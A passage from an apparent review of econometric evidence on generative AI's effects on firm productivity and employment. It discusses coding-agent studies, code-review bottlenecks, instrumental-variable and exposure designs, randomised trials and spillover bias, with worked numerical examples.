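| Completed tasks and projects | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |
| Employment | No significant change | No significant change |

These are averages for whole firms, including engineers who did not use the tools. If half of a firm's engineers used an agent and wrote 60 percent more code, the firm's total would rise by 30 percent.

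Chen and Stratton measure finished work in Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks. A team closes an issue in Jira when the work is in use, and an epic when a whole feature or project is complete. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent of its earlier average. The count of finished work would understate output if engineers had taken on bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take. The average predicted time did not change.

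The difference between the estimated effects on code and on finished work is more credible than either estimate alone, because a firm that was expanding when it adopted AI would probably have increased both anyway. If expanding firms did adopt earlier, the true effect on finished work would be even smaller than the estimate. The same bias could hide a decline in jobs.

For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in overall employment, measured from LinkedIn profiles, and of more than 13.8 percent in the number of engineers active on Jellyfish. The first limit excludes a decline as large as the 8 percent in Denmark, at least at these firms and over this period. The second still allows a large fall in the number of engineers. If engineers make up a fifth of a company's staff, cutting their number by 13 percent lowers overall headcount by only 2.6 percent, so neither limit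 rules it out.

### The code-review bottleneck

Code review may explain why so much extra code produces so little extra software. Another engineer has to check most code before it goes into use. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Extra review work can absorb the whole gain. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week, each taking one hour to review, and has 110 hours a week for review. Agents raise the number of changes to 130, but each now takes 1.1 hours to review because the code is less clear. The team can approve 110/1.1 = 100 changes a week, the same as before, and the other 30 join a queue. Output grows only if engineers move from writing code to reviewing it, or if reviewing gets faster.

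Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same weakening between writing code and releasing software. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, is

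output = [ ½·C^(−3) + ½·H^(−3) ]^(−1/3)

C is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the work that still depends on people. Both start at one. Raising C by 30 percent increases output by 11 percent, and doubling it increases output by 21 percent. If H doesn't grow, output can't rise by more than 26 percent, however large C becomes. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage, so counting apps would also overstate how much useful software AI had added.

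According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Chen and Stratton's November revision of their study covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. After firms adopt agents, lines of code rise by 44 percent, pull requests by 36 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent, though the last estimate is of borderline statistical significance. The increase in resolved issues is above the 12 percent that the August version ruled out. The sample of firms changed and the tools improved during the added months, so the earlier limit did not apply to later agents.

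The review bottleneck remains in the revised figures. Approval took 56 percent longer, and Chen and Stratton estimate that firms devoted 23 percent less labour to coding and 43 percent more to review. Pull requests per unit of coding labour therefore rose by about 76 percent (1.357/0.773), more than five times the increase in finished tasks. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the slower reviews may have kept quality up. Extra reviewers are hard to find quickly, since 83 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

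Automating review could ease this constraint. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the load on each reviewer roughly doubled after adoption and that automated review overtook human review, while the share of changes accepted and the share later reversed both held steady. In Chen and Stratton's revised sample, 79 percent of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did the bulk of the reviewing at most firms.

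Measurement error may also explain some of the missing output. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption to the first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If the later study dates it similarly, engineers who used personal accounts at firms without a licence would make all the estimates too small. That error would not explain why the effect on code was so much larger than the effect on finished work.

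### The productivity J-curve

A firm may look less productive while it reorganises around AI. Staff spend time on training, cleaning up data and redesigning how they work. This creates lasting value, but accounts don't record it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve.

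Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. Without AI, its output would stay at 100.

| Year after adoption | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees busy reorganising | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra output from earlier reorganising | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Measured output | 90 | 101 | 109 | 109 |
| Average measured effect to date (%) | −10 | −4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

Even with no statistical errors, a study that ended after two years would find that AI reduced productivity, one that ended after three would find no effect, and one that ended after four would find a gain.

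The dip overstates the loss from adopting AI, because in the first year the firm produced ten employees' worth of reorganisation as well as 90 units of output. The later gain overstates the benefit, because by the third year the firm is using an asset that took 15 units of work to build and is not counted in its measured capital. If depreciation and forgone returns on that asset come to 20 percent of its value each year, then 3 of the 9 extra units only offset them, and the other 6 are a true gain in TFP.

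The best firm-level evidence comes from US manufacturing. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used confidential Census Bureau data on manufacturers' use of AI in 2017 and 2021. They found that AI lowered productivity and profitability in the short run, while earlier adopters grew faster over time. Adopters also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and shed workers, which suggests they were rearranging production. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of the decline came from abandoning structured management practices.

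The later growth was measured only among firms that survived, so it is a weaker guide to what a new adopter should expect. If reorganising around AI pushes some weaker firms out of business, average growth among the survivors will be higher than among all adopters. The study also concerns industrial AI, mostly from before ChatGPT. Opening chatbot accounts for office staff takes much less reorganisation than rebuilding a production line, so the dip may be smaller.

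The J-curve is a serious problem for studies of generative AI because most adopters are recent. If 80 firms in the example are in their first year and 20 are in their third, the average effect is −6.2 percent, even though every firm will eventually gain. An estimator that handles staggered adoption correctly would still give −6.2 percent, since that is the true average of measured effects so far. Reporting effects by event time, using the same firms at every point, is more informative than a single average.

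Researchers can also easily use a J-curve to excuse a disappointing result, because a tool that doesn't work would produce the same loss in the first year of the example. To tell a J-curve from a tool that doesn't work, they need to observe the same firms recovering, or at least measure the time and money those firms put into reorganising. Rice and Guerrini do neither when they compare the years before and after ChatGPT.

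### What executives report

Researchers can also ask managers what effect AI has had. This doesn't require comparison firms, but it does require managers to know what would have happened without AI.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 percent reported that AI had no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on sales per employee. These answers are compatible with a modest average effect. If sales per employee rose by 5 percent at each of the other 11 percent of firms, the average gain across all firms would be 0.55 percent.

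The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. US employees expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The two groups cannot both be right about the same firms, and neither has a track record of forecasting AI's effects.

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to estimate the effect of AI on output per worker and, separately, its effects on revenue and employment. Subtracting the employment effect from the revenue effect gives a second measure of productivity, the implied effect on revenue per worker. The table gives average effects in percent. Large firms are those with at least 500 employees.

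| | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.54 | 1.04 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| Employment | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.70 |
| Implied revenue per worker | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.53 |
| Output per worker, as reported | 1.67 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 3.06 |

For 2025, the reported gain is three times the implied gain at small firms and twice the implied gain at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delay, because time saved and better quality take a while to increase revenue. They point out that the gains reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so the match shows only that the executives expect the revenue to arrive.

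The code-review results suggest another explanation. Managers may notice faster work on particular tasks while a bottleneck elsewhere keeps the firm from selling more. In that case, waiting would not close the gap unless the bottleneck eased. Some of the gap could also come from the answer categories. Executives chose ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the study converted to midpoints, so a 1.2 percent gain in output per worker would count as 3 percent and a 0.8 percent gain in revenue as zero. Baslandze and colleagues report similar results with other conversion methods.

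The executives' figures are far smaller than several estimates from comparing firms. An average employment effect of −0.01 percent in 2025 is hard to reconcile with a 10 percent gain at heavy spenders or an 8 percent loss at Danish adopters, even after accounting for the many light users and non-users in the surveys. The survey average is closer to Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant change.

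Executives may overlook real effects of AI, particularly when a firm shrinks by hiring fewer people, as the Danish adopters did. Nobody has to decide to replace a particular employee, so a manager may not think of AI as the reason. In the United States, executives at firms that spend heavily on AI may instead be right to see no effect. If a start-up raised money, bought AI tools and hired ten people, its finance chief would probably attribute the hiring to the funding, perhaps correctly.

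## Designs that do not rely on the firm's own choice of date

A funding round or a plan to cut staff can lead a firm to adopt AI and can also change its output and employment directly. Some researchers therefore look for differences in AI use that the firm did not choose. They use outside events that led some firms to adopt sooner, compare firms or jobs that were more exposed to AI when it became available with those that were less exposed, or assign access to AI by lottery.

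### Instruments for adoption

An instrument changes whether a firm adopts AI without affecting its results in any other way. Suppose an AI vendor has time to visit only half of 1,000 firms and picks them by lottery. A year later, 50 percent of the visited firms use AI, compared with 30 percent of the rest, and productivity is 0.8 percent higher at the visited firms. If the visits mattered only by leading firms to adopt, the 20 extra adopters in every hundred firms account for the whole difference:

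effect of adoption = 0.8 / 0.20 = 4 percent

| Type of firm | Share of firms | If visited | If not visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 30% | Adopts | Adopts |
| Compliers | 20% | Adopts | Does not adopt |
| Never-takers | 50% | Does not adopt | Does not adopt |

The visits change only the compliers' decisions, so 4 percent is the average gain to compliers. The always-takers, who adopt even without a visit, may gain much more. The calculation also assumes that no visit deters a firm that would otherwise have adopted.

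Small violations of these assumptions can bias the estimate substantially, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies any direct effect of the visits on productivity by five. If the salespeople also gave management advice that raised productivity by 0.2 percent at every visited firm, the ratio would be 1.0/0.20, or 5 percent.

### Why growing effects cause trouble

When an instrument reaches firms at different dates, researchers can combine it with difference-in-differences. Miyaji (2024), in *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, takes each group of firms that the instrument reached on the same date and divides one DiD by another:

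effect on compliers = DiD in the outcome / DiD in the adoption rate

The controls are firms not yet exposed to the instrument. The parallel trends assumption must hold for adoption as well as for the outcome.

The method also assumes that the outcome depends only on whether a firm uses AI now, and not on how long it has used it. This is doubtful for AI. Suppose each year of use adds 4 percent to productivity, and the vendor's visits have two effects. They persuade 20 firms in every hundred to adopt at the start of the year instead of not at all, and they lead the 30 always-takers to adopt at the start of the year instead of halfway through. By the end of the year the compliers have gained 4 percent, and the always-takers have gained 4 percent instead of 2. The ratio is

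(0.20 × 4 + 0.30 × 2) / 0.20 = 7 percent

The numerator includes the always-takers' extra gain, but these firms don't count in the denominator because they would have adopted by then anyway. The estimate is therefore 7 percent, although no firm has gained more than 4 percent.

The usual fixed-effects regression with an instrument has the added problem of using already-treated units as comparisons. When Miyaji re-estimated the return to schooling in the United Kingdom, this regression gave a negative estimate that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dividing one DiD by another, without using already-treated units as comparisons, gave a return of 0.24, or 0.16 after adjusting for age.

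### GitHub's contract reviews

The most convincing instrument so far is the date of a firm's regular contract review with GitHub. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Lindsey Raymond and Eleanor Dillon studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub. (GitHub belongs to Microsoft, where Dillon works.) The reviews bring together the legal, security and purchasing staff who must approve new software, so firms with an early review could more easily buy Copilot when GitHub launched it for enterprises in January 2023. The review dates were already scheduled the month before the launch.

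Twelve months after a review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review. The table gives the effects on technical staff in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Effect of a review | Implied effect of Copilot (divided by 0.193) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hiring | −7.9 (3.8) | −41 |
| Headcount | −1.6 (1.8) | −8 |

A fall of 41 log points is a 34 percent fall. Raymond and Dillon's quarterly estimate is a 29 percent fall in hiring, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much Copilot reduced it.

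They report no detectable change in headcount, but their estimate does not rule out large changes. Dividing the confidence interval for headcount by 0.193 gives a range from about −27 to +10 log points for the firms whose adoption the reviews changed. That range includes both the 8 percent fall in Denmark and the 10 percent gain at heavy AI spenders in the United States, though those studies cover all staff.

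Several checks support the design. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so reviews do not simply coincide with budget cuts. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the later reviews. Firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed the biggest accounts early in the calendar year, but allowing for different trends by size and sector barely changed the estimates.

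The assumption that the effect doesn't depend on length of use is weaker. Before their review, about 4 percent of firms without Copilot adopted it each month, so for many firms the review only brought adoption forward. If Copilot reduces hiring more as firms gain experience with it, the 29 percent estimate is too large. The assumption is very unlikely to hold for headcount, which depends on how many months of lower hiring have accumulated.

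The first-stage estimates also show why the choice of controls matters. A review raised adoption by 8.6 points after six months and by 19.3 after twelve, a further rise of 10.7. If a regression used firms reviewed six months earlier as controls for newly reviewed firms, the reviews would add 8.6 points to adoption among the new group over the next six months and 10.7 among the controls, so a review would appear to reduce adoption by 2.1 points. Raymond and Dillon avoid this by using the imputation estimator.

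They also ran ordinary event-study regressions around each firm's own adoption date. These regressions associate Copilot with 5.1 percent less technical hiring and 1.8 percent more technical staff. Adopters had hired heavily in 2021 and then slowed, so their hiring was falling while their headcount was still high. A researcher could have reported a negative or positive effect on employment from the same firms, depending on whether they measured hiring or headcount.

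### European firms and their US counterparts

In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues use a different instrument for a survey of about 12,000 European firms. They match each firm with US firms of the same sector and size that have similar innovation, investment, management practices and external finance. The instrument is the share of those US firms that use AI. If 40 percent of a Spanish manufacturer's US counterparts use AI, the manufacturer gets a value of 0.4 whether or not it uses AI itself.

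One study estimates that AI adoption raises labour productivity by 4 percent without reducing employment in the short run. Adopters also pay higher wages. The productivity gain comes from more capital per worker.

The study discussed in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* uses AI adoption by matched US firms as an instrument for adoption by EU firms. The rationale, as quoted by a reader in the comments, is that US firms operate under different institutions and policies, so their adoption should reflect technology and not conditions in Europe. This deals with bias from, say, a European subsidy that raises both AI use and productivity, but not with bias from the characteristics used for matching. An EU firm's US counterparts depend on its own sector, size, management and finances, so the instrument largely summarizes those characteristics, and well-managed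 firms are probably more productive even without AI.

Suppose one group of European firms is better managed than another. Adoption is 50 percent in the first group and 30 percent in the second, and the same is true of their US counterparts. If better management makes the first group 0.8 percent more productive and AI has no effect on productivity, the ratio of the productivity gap to the adoption gap is again 0.8/0.20, or 4 percent.

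Aldasoro and colleagues control for country, sector, year and financial variables. Controlling fully for everything used in the matching would remove this bias, but also most of the variation in the instrument. The estimate therefore depends on some characteristic that predicts AI use but has no other link to productivity, and it is hard to think of one. They also found that the European firms closely resemble their US matches, but the assumption is about how European firms with high values of the instrument compare with those with low values. A better test would be whether the instrument predicts productivity in years before these firms used AI.

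Two other details are reasons for caution. Aldasoro and colleagues count firms as adopters if they use "big data analytics and AI", which is broader than AI alone. The role of capital is also a little suspicious. If output rises by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of extra capital, a 4 percent gain from capital alone requires about 13 percent more capital per worker. Firms that were already investing heavily could show that gain without AI.

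### Adoption elsewhere in the company

A multinational's foreign affiliate may get AI because managers in another country decided to adopt it. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) use this fact to study such affiliates in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*. Their data cover 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They infer adoption from job advertisements that involve generative AI, and compare affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies.

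The junior share of the workforce fell at affiliates of adopters, mainly because senior employment grew. In an office with 40 junior and 60 senior staff, hiring six more seniors would lower the junior share from 40 to 38 percent without any job losses, while dismissing four juniors would lower it by about the same amount. Chandar and Klein Teeselink find suggestive evidence that total employment grew modestly, which is closer to the US result for heavy spenders than to the Danish one.

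The design avoids bias from the local manager's reasons for adopting AI, but not from the parent company's. A company that is expanding worldwide may advertise AI jobs at headquarters and hire senior staff at a foreign affiliate at the same time. The affiliate's growth would then follow the parent's adoption even if AI had no effect. Dating adoption from job advertisements makes this bias more likely, because a growing company places more of them.

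*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses the supply of AI graduates from universities as an instrument for AI adoption. Firms tend to recruit from the same universities every year, so when one of those universities produces more AI graduates, its regular employers can adopt AI at lower cost. With this instrument, AI adoption raised growth in revenue, measured productivity, profits and employment, and the estimates were about 30 percent larger than those from ordinary regressions. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to adoption by large, profitable firms, which usually grow more slowly than small ones and so pull down the ordinary estimates. The difference could also arise because firms that respond to the supply of graduates gain more from AI than the average adopter, or because those universities were producing better graduates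 in other fields too.

The adoption measure in this study is a firm's employment of people who develop AI, with data through 2023. The estimates provide little evidence about how buying chatbot subscriptions affects a firm.

### A common date and different exposure

Another way to avoid a firm's adoption date is to ignore it. Exposure designs take a date that was the same for everybody, usually the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compare firms or jobs that had more to do with AI beforehand with those that had less:

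y_it = a_i + b_t + θ·(X_i × Post_t) + e_it

X_i is firm i's exposure, measured before ChatGPT's release, and Post_t equals one after the release. The design assumes that more and less exposed firms would have changed in parallel without ChatGPT.

The coefficient θ measures the effect of exposure, not of adoption. An accounting firm that never uses AI still counts as highly exposed. Suppose adoption reduces employment by 4 percent, and 50 percent of highly exposed firms adopt, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The exposure estimate is then −0.8 percent. Dividing by the 20-point gap in adoption would recover the −4 percent, but this uses exposure as an instrument for adoption, which is valid only if exposure affects employment solely through the firm's own adoption. This condition fails if, for example, an exposed firm's customers start using AI to do the work themselves.

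*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures a firm's exposure by how strongly its share price tended to rise with total use of AI agents. It finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicted 4.7 percent lower growth in job postings in the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent. But a firm can be highly exposed by this measure without using agents. For example, a cloud company's shares might rise with agent use because it rents out the computing power, and it might cut hiring to pay for data centres.

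### Spending on freelancers

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) applied the design to firms in Ramp's payment data that were buying work on online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. Exposure was the share of a firm's spending that went to those marketplaces. By the third quarter of 2025, that share had fallen 15 percentage points more at the most exposed firms than at the least exposed, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen 0.8 points more.

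Stevens reports that for each dollar they cut from freelance work, the most exposed firms spent 3 cents more on AI and the next group spent 30 cents more. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents for the most exposed firms, rather than 3. The gap between 3 and 30 cents alone makes the saving very uncertain.

A larger problem is that exposure is measured by the earlier level of the outcome. If every firm halved its freelance spending for reasons unrelated to AI, a firm that began at 20 percent would fall by 10 points and one that began at 1 percent would fall by half a point. This difference would appear in the regression as an effect of ChatGPT. Spending would also fall at firms that happened to have a big freelance project in early 2022, and the sample excludes firms that bought no freelance work at the time, whose later increases could have offset that fall. Stevens acknowledges a possible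 pre-trend, since the most exposed firms had been spending significantly more in late 2021.

AI probably replaced some of this work. The review *AI and jobs* reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent on online labour markets, while demand for AI-related work rose. But if AI caused only half of the fall in Stevens's data, the cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work would be twice his figure. Less freelance work also doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. Firms in Ramp's data that spent heavily on AI were adding employees, and a growing firm may bring in-house work that it used to buy.

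### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026), the best-known exposure study, compares jobs rather than firms, using payroll records for millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 percent relative to employment in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

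The 19 percent figure comes from comparing occupations across the whole sample, so it includes any difference between the companies that employ them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also compare jobs within firms, giving each firm its own intercept in every period. If a company loses a big client and stops hiring in all departments, that intercept absorbs the fall. The estimates therefore measure the change in exposed jobs relative to other jobs at the same company. The intercept also absorbs any effect of AI on the company's total size, so these estimates do not show whether AI-using firms grow or shrink.

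Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that AI is not the main cause of the fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT for companies.

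A general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. After a year with no hiring and no dismissals, everyone is a year older. The 22–25 group has lost a quarter of its members, because nobody has replaced the 25-year-olds who turned 26, while older groups have gained as many people as they lost.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* with evidence that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. They concede part of the point about timing, because the decline within firms becomes significant only in 2024 and other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. By October 2025 the within-firm gap had reached about 16 percent.

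Their August note, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence against interest rates as the cause than it seems, because a single lasting drop in hiring would also widen the gap for years. If hiring of 22-year-olds in exposed occupations dropped by 20 percent in 2022 and stayed there, the 22–25 group would be 5 percent smaller after one year and 10 percent smaller after two, and would keep shrinking until 2026. A gap that widens well beyond 2026 would be harder to explain this way. Even so, something must have kept hiring low for four years, and higher interest rates are not an obvious reason for a decline specific to exposed jobs within the same firm.

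The within-firm evidence has become less secure. After improvements to the data, the estimates still have the same sign but depend more on how the regression is set up. The gap also shrinks after controls for education and is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and some differences in trend began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive, not causal.

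In the GitHub study, Raymond and Dillon estimate that a wider contraction in technical jobs explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. But they also find that, at the firms whose adoption the reviews changed, Copilot reduced hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40 percent and did not reduce hiring of experienced ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen describe the same pattern, but Raymond and Dillon's design does not depend on the date of ChatGPT's release.

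### Lotteries among workers

Assigning access at random prevents selection in who chooses to use AI. It also prevents managers from deciding who goes first, as they could in the staggered rollout at the customer-service company. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports the largest experiments with coding assistants. It combines three trials of GitHub Copilot, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 46 percent.

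*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports a six-month trial that randomised access to an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings among 7,137 workers at 66 companies. In the second half of the trial, workers who used the assistant spent two hours less on email each week. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work that people did.

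These experiments give good estimates of what a tool does for a worker, but not of what it does to the number of workers. Both groups have the same employer, and a decision to hire fewer people next year affects the company as a whole. Raymond and Dillon set out what else matters, for any group of staff and in logs:

change in staff = change in the firm's work + change in the group's share of it − change in productivity

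A 26 percent rise in productivity is 23 log points. If the group's share of the work stays the same, the effect on the number of developers depends on how much more software the firm wants.

| Change in the firm's software work | Change in number of developers |
|---|---|
| None | −21% |
| +26% | None |
| +50% | +19% |

A lottery among developers could give an estimate of 26 percent in every row. Work may also shift from juniors to senior engineers if the senior engineers start using AI for tasks they used to delegate. This may be why junior hiring fell in the GitHub study, even though experiments tend to find the largest productivity gains among novices.

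### A lottery among firms

Measuring the effect on total employment requires randomising whole firms. An AI vendor could recruit firms that are willing to wait, group them by size, sector and recent growth, and draw lots within each group to decide when each firm gets access. One third would get access for all their staff immediately, one third after six months and the rest after eighteen months. Researchers would use payroll records to track headcount and hiring, record each firm's spending on other AI products, and compare firms that had access with those still waiting.

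If adoption dates were drawn by lot, a funding round would be as likely to come just before adoption as just after. Firms that know their date may still hire less while they wait, so the vendor should announce each date only shortly beforehand.

Some firms would ignore the tool and some on the waiting list would buy another one. The lottery would then be an instrument, and the gap in adoption would largely determine how many firms the trial needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 percent level, the number in each of two equal groups is roughly

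n = 16·σ² / (effect × gap in adoption)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of firms' employment growth. The table assumes that it is 20 percent.

| True effect of adoption on headcount | Gap of 100 points | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 100 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 2 percent | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |

A trial of a few hundred firms would detect an effect as large as the Danish estimate if most of the waiting firms stayed off AI. Detecting an average effect of 2 percent would take thousands of firms. Raymond and Dillon consider experiments across firms generally infeasible, and persuading firms to go without AI for eighteen months will get harder. Vendors could more easily randomise discounts or early access to a new product, but both would probably produce a smaller difference in adoption between the groups.

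A large company could randomise the date at which each branch gets AI. A shared payroll system makes the data cleaner, but the branches may share a hiring budget too. If head office responded to AI by freezing recruitment everywhere, comparing branches would not show the freeze's effect on employment. Branches can also take work from each other. If five jobs moved from a branch without AI to one of equal size with it, the second would have ten more jobs than the first, although the company's total employment had not changed. Randomising the date by region would reduce this problem if the regions did not share work or staff, but would leave fewer units to compare.

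## Effects on competitors and the step to economy-wide totals

Even if a perfect lottery decided which firms adopted AI, one firm's adoption could still affect other firms, an effect statisticians call a spillover. A firm without AI may lose customers to a competitor that has it, or may copy what the competitor does. Every estimator described so far relies on the assumption that a firm's outcome depends only on its own adoption, which statisticians call no interference.

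Suppose that adopters and comparison firms would have been on parallel trends if no firm had adopted AI. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that DiD then measures the gap between two effects:

DiD = A − C

A is the average effect on adopters of all adoption to date, including their own. C is the average effect of that adoption on the comparison firms. The data show the difference, A − C, but not the size or even the sign of A or C.

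### Which way spillovers bias the estimate

DiD estimates A with a bias of −C, so the bias always has the opposite sign to the spillover on comparison firms. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) gives the example of a policy that also benefits neighboring untreated areas, which leads researchers to underestimate the policy's effect.

| What adopters do | Effect on comparison firms | DiD compared with A |
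|---|---|---|
| Win customers from them | Sales and employment fall | Too high |
| Hire their staff | Employment falls and wages rise | Too high for employment, too low for wages |
| Cut prices | Revenue falls | Too high for revenue |
| Develop practices that others copy | Productivity rises | Too low |
| Buy more from suppliers | Suppliers' sales and employment rise | Too low |
| Hire fewer people | Recruitment gets easier | Too low for employment |

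Several of these effects can happen to the same firm. An accounting practice without AI might lose clients to an adopter but find it easier to recruit the trainees that the adopter no longer wants.

### From adopters to total employment

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, 250 work at firms that adopt AI and 750 at firms that don't. Adoption causes the adopters to grow by 6 percent and the other firms to shrink by 2 percent.

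| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 250 | 265 | +6% |
| Other firms | 750 | 735 | −2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

DiD subtracts the 2 percent fall in employment at the other firms from the 6 percent rise at the adopters, which gives an effect of 6 − (−2) = 8 percent. Multiplying this by the adopters' quarter of employment would imply that AI raised total employment by 2 percent, but AI only moved 15 jobs from the other firms to the adopters and left the total unchanged.

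If s is the adopters' share of employment, the change in the total is

s·A + (1 − s)·C = s·DiD + C

The multiplication is therefore wrong by exactly C. An estimate of 8 percent is compatible with very different totals:

| Effect on adopters (%) | Effect on other firms (%) | DiD (%) | Total employment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | +4 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | +2 |
| 6 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | −6 | 8 | −4 |

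The same arithmetic applies to job losses. If adopters shrink by 6 percent and other firms grow by 2 percent because they hire the people adopters would have hired, DiD gives an estimate of −8 percent, about the size of the Danish one, but total employment is again unchanged.

### Why the period intercepts absorb common effects

Some effects of AI reach every firm, whether or not it has adopted. Wages may rise because adopters are hiring, for example, or customers may start doing with a chatbot what they used to pay for. Let S_t be the share of firms that have adopted by period t, and let γ be the effect of that share on every firm:

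y_it = a_i + b_t + β·D_it + γ·S_t + e_it

S_t and the period intercept b_t are each the same for all firms in a period. Adding any number k to γ and subtracting k·S_t from each b_t leaves the predictions unchanged, so the regression cannot estimate γ. The newer estimators have the same limitation, because subtracting the comparison firms' change also removes the common effect. More firms, more accurate adoption dates or a lottery within the same market would not help. Macroeconomists call this the missing intercept problem.

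The common effect can be larger than the effect that DiD does measure, and can have the opposite sign. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, illustrate this with an industry of many suppliers selling the same product. Suppose each firm initially has revenue of $100, AI raises an adopter's output by 10 percent, and the price has to fall by about 2 percent for customers to buy 1 percent more. The results depend on how many firms adopt:

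| Share of firms that adopt | Adopter's revenue | Other firm's revenue | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $109.80 | $99.80 | $10.00 |
| 25% | $104.70 | $95.20 | $9.50 |
| 50% | $99.80 | $90.70 | $9.10 |
| 100% | $90.90 | – | – |

The DiD estimate stays above $8 as long as there are comparison firms, but an adopter's true gain falls from $9.80 to zero by the time half the firms have adopted. When every firm has adopted, each has lost $9.10. Adopting is still the right choice for a firm at every stage, because it would earn less without AI. The industry also produces 10 percent more than before, and customers receive the benefit through lower prices, so the fall in revenue does not mean that AI has failed.

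Studying AI while few firms use it doesn't solve the problem. In the first row, the DiD estimate nearly equals the effect on adopters, but neither number can be used to infer the loss when everyone adopts. Minton and Mulligan add that a study with a small share of adopters has little power to detect spillovers.

### Robots in French factories

The best earlier evidence on spillovers from automation comes from industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. The 598 that bought robots accounted for about 20 percent of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew 10.9 percent more at these firms than at similar firms in the same industry and area, or 5.4 percent more when larger firms are given more weight.

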